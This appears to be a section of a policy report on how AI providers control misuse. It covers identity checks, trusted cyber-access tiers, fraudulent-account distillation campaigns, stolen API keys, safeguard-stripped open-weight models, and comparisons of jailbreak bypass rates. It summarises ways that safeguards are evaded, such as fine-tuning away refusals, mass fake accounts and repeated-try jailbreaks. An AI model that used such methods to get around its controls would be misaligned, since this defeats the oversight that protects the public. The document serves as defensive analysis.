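In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares AI companies' checks with those of banks. A bank confirms that a customer's identity is real before opening an account. It also establishes what activity is normal for that customer so that it can spot unusual activity, and it monitors high-risk customers more closely. AI providers can confirm an identity in several ways, some much stronger than others.

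| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Someone can read mail sent there | Who that person is |
| Phone number | Someone can receive a code on that number | Whether the number is the customer's own |
| Payment card | The card works | Whether the customer stole it |
| Identity document and live selfie | The person at the camera matches a document that looks genuine | What that person will do, and who else will use the account |
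| Organisation records | A business with that name and address exists | Who controls it, and which employees use the account |
| Review of intended use | The applicant has a plausible reason, sometimes with evidence | Whether the real use matches it |

Even the strongest of these checks establishes only who is making a request, not whether the request is acceptable. If the man who wants a sexual picture of his colleague shows his passport, the service still doesn't know whether she consented.

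Verifying a customer's identity makes him easier to trace and limits how often he can try to get a forbidden picture. Suppose each forbidden request has a 3 percent chance of success, and the provider closes an account after three blocked requests. With one account, his chance of getting a forbidden picture is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9 percent. With ten accounts, it rises to about 60 percent. If the provider accepts each identity document only once, he needs nine other people's documents to open all ten. None of this helps if the provider's filters don't notice the forbidden requests.

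### Who has to show identification

Most people can use a chatbot without proving who they are, but OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some customers for proof. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two procedures, and a product may require either or both. A business gives its legal name, address and accurate information about its activities or intended use, and OpenAI may compare the answers with official registers. An individual photographs an original, physical identity document and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access if someone tries to verify several.

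OpenAI has used this check to control access to an image generator. In 2025, users complained in a forum thread, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, that unverified organisations could not use gpt-image-1 through its API. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI was verifying organisations, not individual users. A verified organisation could therefore offer image editing to thousands of unverified people.

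OpenAI may also ask ordinary users for a government document to confirm that they are eligible for its services. Its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company makes no exceptions. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists three occasions for a check: when a customer wants certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, and for other safety or legal reasons. The customer needs a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic can still ban customers after they pass the check.

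Anthropic also checks the identity of users it already suspects. If its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, they can require the user to verify their identity, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic bans accounts that fail. This approach spares most users the check, but it misses abusers who attract no suspicion.

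### Trusted access for security work

The most developed identity-check schemes are in computer security, where the same request may come from a criminal or from someone paid to find the weakness first. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. The programme is now called Daybreak, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that OpenAI added the Blue and Red tiers in August. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October.

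| Tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of security work on GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and checking of suspected weaknesses |
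| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and development of attack tools |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

OpenAI says a contract or purchase does not guarantee access to Daybreak, and an organisation in the Red tier needs separate approval for the more advanced GPT-6 Cyber. Individuals go through a government ID check and a know-your-customer (KYC) check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also sign in with a physical security key, which makes an approved account harder to steal. Organisations describe their planned use on a form, and OpenAI makes their answers part of the contract, so a false answer could count as a breach.

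Anthropic asks for more evidence as the risk rises. A small testing firm that lacks the usual accreditations can apply for Red Team Access if it registered its business at least a year ago, advertises its services publicly and employs at least two certified testers. It also needs a client reference or a redacted contract or report from the past 12 months. A fraudster could invent all this, but would have to start a year ahead and repeat the work for each fake firm. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although Red Team decisions currently take longer. It reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

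Approval doesn't remove every control. Anthropic still forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses in every tier, and it generally keeps records of members' use to look for abuse. Both companies say that approved users may still encounter refusals and blocks. Neither lets members offer the relaxed model to their own customers by default, although Anthropic approves some services and products separately.

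These programmes use identity checks mainly to relax controls for people the provider trusts. An unverified criminal faces the same refusals as before, and the direct effect is fewer false positives for professionals. Any reduction in misuse is indirect, because a provider that exempts defenders can apply stricter filters to everyone else without blocking the defenders' work. The provider has to weigh that reduction against the harm done by approved users who turn out to be dishonest or lose control of their accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their entry rules, but not the share of approved users who later break them.

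### Tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts

The largest published failures involve distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Companies commonly distil their own models, but Anthropic forbids rivals to distil Claude and doesn't sell access to it in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned one, another replaced it.

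The problem continued after the February disclosure. By June, Anthropic was accusing Alibaba alone of using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. Anthropic's September threat report gave new figures for five companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
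| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Anthropic itself attributed these campaigns to companies it competes with. But according to Just Security, OpenAI also told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

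Most of this activity was copying rather than fraud or sexual abuse, but the same resellers also serve people who harm the public directly. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used resold access to run more than 20 dating apps whose users believed they were talking to real people. In two weeks of April 2026, the studio used more than 4,700 invented characters to talk with at least 25,000 people. Its requests looked like ordinary role-play, so a filter had little to detect. Knowing that the customer was a dating company that advertised its service as fully human would have given Anthropic a much better clue.

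Checks on organisations have a related weakness, because a company can act through another company. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes reports that firms including ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services. Anthropic also says that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, ran a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. A business register would confirm that such a company exists but might not show who controls it.

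### The cost of another account

A fake account costs little per request if the provider lets it make many requests. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Zhipu's 273 accounts averaged about 1,100 each per day.

Suppose the provider limited each account to 100 exchanges a day. A campaign of 3 million exchanges a day would then need 30,000 accounts. At a hypothetical price of $1 for an account with a verified phone number, the accounts would cost $30,000, a small expense for a large company. If requiring a face-matched identity document raised the price to $100, they would cost $3 million, and the company would have to pay again whenever the provider closed them. The limit would also hinder honest programmers, who can easily make more than 100 requests a day.

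A man who wants one picture of one colleague needs only one account, so the stricter check raises his cost from $1 to $100. That may deter him if he is acting on impulse, but not if he is determined. Identity checks should therefore be more effective against bulk abuse than against a single act, unless the person fears being traced.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) has since given early evidence that new defences against copying cut the amount of harvested data by about 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the reduction to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning. Those safeguards make each account less useful to a copier, whoever owns it, so the reduction is not evidence that identity checks work.

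### Stolen access

An abuser who steals a verified customer's access doesn't have to pass an identity check. Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a long secret code that works like a password. Requests made with a stolen key look to the provider like the customer's own, and the customer may not notice the theft until the bill arrives.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group, Storm-2139, that used customers' exposed credentials to get into their accounts on services including Azure OpenAI Service, which rents OpenAI's models to businesses. The group altered what the services would do and resold access, with instructions for making forbidden content. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft's legal complaint alleges that the defendants misused OpenAI's DALL·E image generator, according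 to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a court let it seize a website that the group depended on. Two months later, the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. After the seizure, suspected members blamed one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. According to one email, a single reselling service had more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft did not confirm the figure when it reported it.

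Microsoft regards the quarrels as a sign that legal action deters such groups. They do suggest that the lawsuit frightened some members, but Microsoft gives no count of forbidden images before and after the lawsuit. The case also shows that a provider can sometimes trace abusers who never gave it their names. This took an investigation and a court order, whereas a record of verified customers might have identified them in minutes.

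Stolen keys can remain useful for a long time. In one case from Anthropic's September report, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the key had expired after seven days, they would have lost access about two weeks sooner, unless they could also steal its replacement. Anthropic requires members of Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys from them on 15 December 2026.

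### What a proper measurement would need

The closest thing to a before-and-after figure comes from outside AI. In December 2023, Microsoft seized websites from Storm-1152, a group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Microsoft reports that sign-up traffic immediately fell by about 60 percent, close to the share of sign-ups that it or its partners had identified as abusive. This suggests that a few sellers can supply much of the market for fake accounts. But the seizure removed a supplier and did not test an identity check. By July 2024, Microsoft was also back in court over the group's attempt to set up again.

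A provider could measure the effect of identity checks by requiring them for a random half of new customers and counting confirmed violations in both halves. It would also have to count the people who left at the check, since some would be abusers and others would dislike handing over a passport. Comparing verified and unverified accounts without random assignment would be misleading. Anthropic sends some customers to verification because they already look suspicious, so verified accounts could have more violations even if the check works well.

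### Privacy, exclusion and anonymity

A provider that collects passports and selfies creates a new target for thieves, and users can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. An identity check can also tie a user's legal name to their chatbot conversations, which may include medical or legal problems. When Anthropic introduced its checks in the spring of 2026, some users worried about how the company would store and use their data, TechRadar reported.

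Anthropic replies that a contractor, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them. It says it doesn't train models on them or share them for marketing. Keeping the documents separate from the conversations limits what a thief could get from one break-in. But Persona still has the documents, and Anthropic will disclose verification data when the law requires it, so these measures offer little reassurance to a dissident who fears a government's legal demands.

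Some honest people can't pass identity checks. In the OpenAI forum thread *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a user reported that the software had misread the language of a document. Someone replied that the system did not allow another try and that support staff could not reset it. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, another user complained that the company had refused access without giving a reason after a scanner accepted the document as genuine. Two complaints are too few to estimate an error rate, but OpenAI confirms that it can't manually override results or explain individual decisions. It now says that some customers may get a retry or an appeal. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a form for people who have used them up.

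OpenAI has also made errors on a larger scale. In its guide to Daybreak problems, it apologises for a technical fault in its verification process that led it to remove access from some individual members of the Blue tier. They had to reapply, with no guarantee of success. OpenAI also excludes people under 18 and those in regions where it doesn't offer the programme, even if they have good reasons for wanting access.

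Tiered checks answer many of these objections. Customers who fail OpenAI's verification keep the access they already had, and most people never need more. OpenAI argues for safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable, with separate routes for legitimate defenders. A check that wrongly rejects 1 percent of honest applicants would shut out 100,000 people if applied to 10 million users, but 500 if applied only to 50,000 security professionals.

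Tiered access works less well for pictures and voices. Few people need help writing an attack on a computer network, so a provider can require an identity check for that without affecting many other customers. But millions of people edit photographs of friends and family with the same tools that abusers use. A provider could ask for identification only when someone wants to edit a real person's body or clone a voice, but that would still affect far more honest customers than the security programmes do. X applied a crude version of this idea when it limited Grok's public image requests to paying users, and abuse continued among subscribers.

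### American proposals for cloud companies

The US government has also considered identity checks for customers who rent computing power. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who train large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal drew on a 2021 executive order that called for the identity checks and a 2023 order that called for the reports on AI training. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order but left the 2021 order in place.

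American telephone companies already have a similar duty, and the carrier in the Biden robocall case paid $1 million for neglecting it. The cloud proposal was narrower in that it covered only foreign customers. It also applied only to rented computers, so it would not have required OpenAI or Anthropic to identify their chatbot users. Its checks could have identified a foreign customer who rented a machine to run a downloaded model, but not someone who ran the same model at home.

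## Which controls survive when a model's weights can be downloaded?

A model's weights (its trained parameters) are ordinary files, and anyone with a copy can run them offline, where no provider can check the prompts or answers. Most of the controls described so far then disappear or depend on the user's cooperation. Before release, the developer can still limit what the model learns, and other companies can make the files harder to find or less profitable to share.

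### The four controls on a private copy

A developer can publish a classifier filter along with the weights, but the user decides whether to switch it on. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, notes that filters often fail to protect open models for this reason. A probe that reads the model's activations has the same weakness, since it would have to run on the user's own computer.

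Identity checks and bans also stop working. A developer can ask for a name before allowing a download, but anyone who downloads the files can pass them on. The developer then can't close a user's account, log prompts or limit attempts, so the man who wants a sexual picture of his colleague could fail 999 times without anyone noticing.

Refusals are part of the weights, so they come with the download, but a small amount of further training can remove them. Whoever does this can share the modified model, so the next user needs no skill. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. The site took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others were still there in November. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, and some people want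 such models for fiction or security research, so the count shows how many are available but not how often they are misused.

Some open-weight models can be misused with little alteration. According to NIST, the American standards agency, British and American government testers gave offensive hacking tasks to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. It was limited mainly by its ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did refuse harmful requests when testers asked plainly.

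The licence still applies to a private copy. A developer could enforce it against a company that openly sells a forbidden product, unless someone left out the terms when redistributing the model, as often happens. But the developer has no practical way to learn what a private user does.

### Measuring the safety gap

FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* offers a way to measure how much dangerous capability a model's refusals hold back. It estimates a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying the share of hazardous biology questions the model answers correctly by the share of dangerous requests it agrees to answer. The safety gap is this product after someone removes the safeguards minus the product before.

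Suppose a small model answers 40 percent of the questions correctly and a large one answers 80 percent. Both comply with 10 percent of dangerous requests as released and 90 percent after their refusal training is removed, and neither loses any knowledge. The small model's score rises by 32 percentage points, from 4 to 36 percent, and the large model's rises by 64 points, from 8 to 72 percent. The refusal training was equally good in both, but the large model's score rises twice as much because it can answer twice as many of the questions.

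FAR.AI found this pattern in Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models had more knowledge, all of them complied far more often without their safeguards, and the gap between the versions with and without safeguards widened with size. The measure is crude, since a model can guess some multiple-choice answers, and answering correctly is much easier than producing a working weapon. It may also understate the gap, because the toolkit tries only two ways of removing safeguards. Even so, a developer that plans to publish weights should test a version without refusals, because the official version's refusal rate is a poor guide to how the versions other people are running a month later will behave.

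Such tests are most useful before release, because nobody can recall the files afterwards. Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by launch day. The companies may have run other tests privately, and some of the 857 models may never have been available for download.

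### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can try to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and can't reproduce it. This is the one control that a user can't simply switch off. Moonshot tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, and published a rare comparison of versions of the model trained with and without the material.

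Moonshot had noticed that its model got better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it that. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training rewards success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, giving it three attempts at each task.

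| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A private user can also make more than three attempts, which would probably narrow the difference further.

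The effect is probably small because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can read a large program and find out why it crashes can often work out how to exploit the crash. Removal may work better for specific knowledge with few other uses, such as how to handle a particular pathogen, but Moonshot's test covers only hacking.

Filtering the training data should also work poorly against deepfakes of real people. Even if a developer removed every nude image from the data, a user could train the downloaded model on new ones. Hawkins and colleagues think developers of open models can't completely prevent deepfakes because further training is so effective.

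Removing an ability from a model takes it away from defenders too. OpenAI and Anthropic can relax their filters for a security team that passes their checks, but Moonshot can't restore the ability for selected users of the same weights. A determined user, honest or not, could train it back in.

### Models built to depict real people

People most often alter image generators to add an ability. A general model may draw a convincing woman but be unable to draw a particular one. Training it further on pictures of her produces a variant, usually a small add-on file, that draws her on request. Hawkins and colleagues found a tutorial that listed the training time as about 15 minutes on a good home computer. They also found creators who had used as few as 20 pictures, and many private people have posted that many of themselves.

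The Oxford researchers counted the variants that anyone could download from Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. By December 2024, the site had 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 times each. The tag was misleading in some cases. More than 1,000 of the variants had tags linking the person to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

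Download counts don't show how many pictures were made or how many people were victims, since one person may download 50 variants and never use them while another makes thousands of pictures with one. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they inferred each variant's purpose from its name, description and tags. About 5,000 of the "Celebrity" variants were tagged "sexy" and only 77 were tagged "nude", but creators had a reason to avoid explicit tags because the site prohibited sexual pictures of real people.

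The researchers also examined variants of two families of open models by hand, leaving out those that few people used.

| Model family and site | Variants examined | Built to depict a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) |
| Stable Diffusion on Civitai | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
| Flux on Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 (14.5%) |
| Flux on Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |

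About 96 percent of the variants that depicted real people depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that any of them had consented. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December, 44 percent of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted a real person.

Hugging Face's policy forbade content published without the consent of the people it represented. That would cover nearly all these variants, but the site seemed to act mainly on complaints. Civitai's policy applied to the pictures on its pages, so it allowed a variant that could produce sexual images of an actress as long as the sample pictures showed her clothed.

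Civitai was stricter about children. The researchers found no variant designed to make photorealistic images of minors, and the site had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. Creators may have hidden some, but a host that looks for forbidden files can evidently keep many of them off its pages. It could also watch repeat uploaders more closely. About half of the 2,804 people who had uploaded "Celebrity" variants had uploaded just one, while the other half accounted for 96 percent of the files, including one user who had uploaded 975.

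The Oxford count covers only images, but voice-cloning models have the same weakness. The consent checks and lists of protected voices described earlier are part of the website, not the model, so a person who runs the software themselves can skip them.

### Why Civitai changed its rules

Civitai banned model variants depicting real people in May 2025, after pressure from card payment processors. It had first tried milder steps. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site stopped creators from earning money on content that depicted real people and made it harder to find. These steps weren't enough to keep its payment service. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site had to stop taking cards on 23 May, so users could no longer buy the credits they used to make images.

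That same week, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. A copy of its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), describes the removal as a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. The site also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a rival site, Tensor.Art, then restricted sexual content and celebrity models because of similar pressure.

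Payment companies can act faster than a court and don't need to prove that any particular picture is illegal. But their pressure is also indiscriminate. Civitai's ban covered even innocuous pictures of real people, so political parody disappeared along with the sexual material. Such pressure works only on sites that need card payments, so it doesn't affect volunteers who share files for free.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users started archiving the variants before the ban took effect and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. That is about 15 percent of what the Oxford researchers counted in December, and a smaller share of what Civitai held by May if its collection had kept growing. The ban therefore probably made most of the variants harder to find, but it couldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.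 None of these reports measures whether people made fewer pictures afterwards.

The displaced files can also move to places with less oversight. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examines underground forums where people who make sexual images of others without consent trade tools and advice. The more technically skilled tend to gather in particular communities. Removing files from a large public site should therefore most hinder people who lack the skill or contacts to find them elsewhere.

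### Open models on someone else's server

Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. Hugging Face offers "Spaces", tools that let people use a model in the browser, and had 1.5 million of them in July 2026, according to AI Forensics (2026). A filter can work there just as it does at OpenAI, because the user doesn't control the computer that runs the model. But AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found signs of output moderation in only 3 percent of the Spaces it audited, although Hugging Face's rules forbid intimate images made without consent.

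*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that researchers tested the most popular image-editing tools with an AI-generated picture of a woman. Seven of the top nine undressed her when simply asked to, a kind of request that ChatGPT and Gemini refuse, according to the article. Of the requests that AI Forensics monitored, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person (about 61 percent of all requests). Nearly 7 percent of the sexual requests targeted a minor. The request percentages don't measure how often the tools complied.

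The host could require a filter before it lists an image editor, or review the most popular tools by hand, so downloadable weights don't explain this failure. In a 30 July letter on the Joint Economic Committee's website, Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face what review it carried out before such tools became public.

Search results and recommendations also matter because casual users have to find a tool first. The OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarises a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group. The report found that YouTube and X had sent more than 5.7 million users to "nudify" apps between December 2025 and March 2026. If the platforms removed those links, some users would search elsewhere, but many might not bother.

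### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40 percent increase compares six months with twelve, so the monthly average rose by more, from 376 to about 1,050, a factor of 2.8. Girls appeared in 98 percent of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

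These are images that analysts found and assessed, so the total depends partly on where they looked. The true number is certainly higher, because people who make such images at home may never post them. The totals also don't separate images made with downloaded models from those made with online services such as Grok. IWF (2026) attributes the growth since 2023 to the tools' availability and ease of use, which could apply to either source. AI images remain a fairly small share of all the abuse material its analysts handle.

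### The case for open release

Open weights have large benefits, some of which come from the same lack of supervision. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to a provider that may log them. A business with its own copy keeps its product even if a provider changes its terms. Several companies can offer the same model and compete on price. Researchers can study how safeguards fail without risking their accounts, and FAR.AI needed the weights to measure the safety gap.

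In the Oxford study, about 93 percent of the Stable Diffusion variants and 71 percent of the Flux variants did not depict an identifiable person. Artists use such variants, for example, to produce styles that a closed service may not offer.

Keeping weights private doesn't guarantee safety either, as Grok's image editor showed. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, uses an attack on Hugging Face to make the same argument, and calls for countries to cooperate on the risks. But a company that runs its own service can correct a mistake. X cut the share of revealing pictures within two weeks once it chose to, while the developers of Flux can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

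Moonshot defends its own release on narrower grounds. It argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that nobody has reviewed for years, and that powerful abilities should spread gradually. It also says the model is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months, so the release doesn't extend what the best available AI can do. But the closed models come with filters, accounts and bans. A criminal may get more from an unrestricted model that solves 81 percent of the tasks than from a better one whose provider blocks his requests and closes his account.

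A delay still has some value in computer security, because defenders can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have an unrestricted equivalent. It does much less for people whose photographs are already online, because they have no comparable way to protect themselves in the meantime.

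## How do bypass rates compare across kinds of control?

Testers have measured how many requests, hours and dollars it takes to bypass the controls on hosted services, but there are few measurements for contract terms and identity checks. The table gives the most informative figures for each control. Where two results differ greatly, it gives both, because an average would not describe any real service.

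| Control | Best figure | Unit | Tester and date | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | 4 of 4 | Products that cloned a voice | Consumer Reports, March 2025 | Customer with public audio |
| Voice-consent check | 2 of 2 bypassed; rate not measured | Companies | Proof News, June 2024 | Journalists |
| Refusals, GPT-6 Astra | 2.7% | Share of high-risk biology jailbreaks | OpenAI, 2026 | Automated attackers aimed at earlier models |
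| Refusals, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98–100%, after 15 to 150 minutes' work | Share of forbidden requests | FAR.AI, 2026 | Professional testers |
| Classifier filters, 2025 version | 4.4%, against 86% without filters | Share of jailbreak prompts | Anthropic, 2025 | Machine-written prompts |
| Classifier filters, later version | 92–100% | Share of 25 biology prompts | Anthropic, 2026 | One strong automated attack |
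| Refusals and filters together | $58 to over $14,000 | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | FAR.AI, July 2026 | Low-effort attacker with FAR.AI's software |
| Refusals and filters together | 10 minutes to over 7 hours | Expert time | UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Specialists |
| Image safeguards, ChatGPT Images 2.5 | 0.5% | Share of adversarial sexual prompts | OpenAI, 2026 | Prompts written to defeat the safeguards |
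| Image safeguards, Grok | 82%, then 67% | Share of plain requests | Reuters, January 2026 | Reporters who disguised nothing |
| Contract terms | Not measured | – | – | – |
| KYC | Not measured | – | – | – |

The closest figure to a bypass rate for contract terms comes from PIRG, whose researchers built a toy chatbot on three providers' platforms in under 15 minutes each. That tested the sign-up process, not whether deployers follow the terms they accept. For identity checks, the closest figure is the size of a network Anthropic described in February 2026, which had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. But Anthropic introduced its identity checks that spring, so the figure shows how easily someone could open accounts without them.

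### Why the figures do not form one scale

OpenAI's 0.5 percent figure can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's dollar figure, because the first describes a single request and the second is the cost of finding a method that works on most requests in a domain. The number of bypasses needed to cause harm also differs. One sexual picture of a real person is harmful by itself, whereas someone who wants to build a weapon needs many correct answers. A 1 percent bypass rate is therefore worse for an image generator than for a chatbot that refuses chemistry questions, if each chatbot failure yields only one answer.

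Two bypass rates may measure different things even when both are percentages. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests and another on 31 percent. The first attack had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98 percent of the time, so the first attack could have scored higher without being more effective per try.

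Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone achieves by sending 160 plain requests to an older Llama model 50 times each. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers was judged a success. The best specialised attack in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88 percent. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference means little, but the result suggests that much of the success of some apparently sophisticated attacks comes from the number of tries.

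The measured bypass rate also depends on which kinds of errors the judge makes. Suppose two services each give forbidden help half the time, and an automated judge grades 80 percent of the answers from each correctly. At the first service, the judge misses 24 percent of the successful bypasses and counts 16 percent of the failed ones as successful. At the second, those rates are 10 and 30 percent. The measured bypass rates will be 46 and 60 percent, although the services are equally safe.

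Some of the 160 supposedly forbidden requests are also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. The test still counts answers to the other nine as unsafe, so a model can get an excellent score by refusing everything.

Finally, attackers differ in skill and patience. Cisco (2026) found that success rates against the same model differed by up to 55 percentage points between single-message attacks and attacks spread over a conversation. For some models, the single-message attacks worked better. Anthropic's two filter results in the table show the same problem within one company.

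Comparisons are much more reliable within a single test. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models. Reuters sent the same or nearly the same requests to Grok and its competitors, and the competitors refused every one. Self-attestation belongs at the bottom of any ranking of controls by strength, because nobody verifies the user's answer and giving a false one takes no skill.

### Attempts at a common measure

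MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has proposed a measure called the resilience gap, which is the share of safe answers to plain hazardous requests minus the share when the same requests are sent as jailbreaks. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested 39 open-weight text models and found that every model did worse under attack, with safe answers falling from 79.9 to 60.1 percent overall, a gap of about 20 percentage points.

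A small gap can accompany poor safety. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 categories, only 6.4 points, but also the lowest share of safe answers under attack, 52.9 percent. The models already gave so many unsafe answers to plain requests that jailbreaks had less room to add more. A buyer therefore needs the share of safe answers with and without attacks, as well as the gap between them. The benchmark also weights every attack method equally, so adding weak methods makes the gap look smaller, even though a real abuser would use whichever method works best.

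The automated evaluator may account for part of the gap. In a calibration test on jailbreaks, it wrongly marked 29.7 percent of safe answers as violations. At that error rate, the benchmark would have recorded at least 29.7 percent violations on plain requests even if every answer were safe, but it recorded about 20 percent. The evaluator therefore probably mislabels safe answers more often on jailbreaks than on plain requests, which would produce a gap even if the models answered both equally safely.

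Goel and colleagues present the benchmark as a draft and acknowledge that the evaluator is not accurate enough for a final version. They also withhold the models' names, so a customer can't use the benchmark to choose between products. MLCommons promised a full version for early 2026 in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, but still lists the benchmark as a draft.

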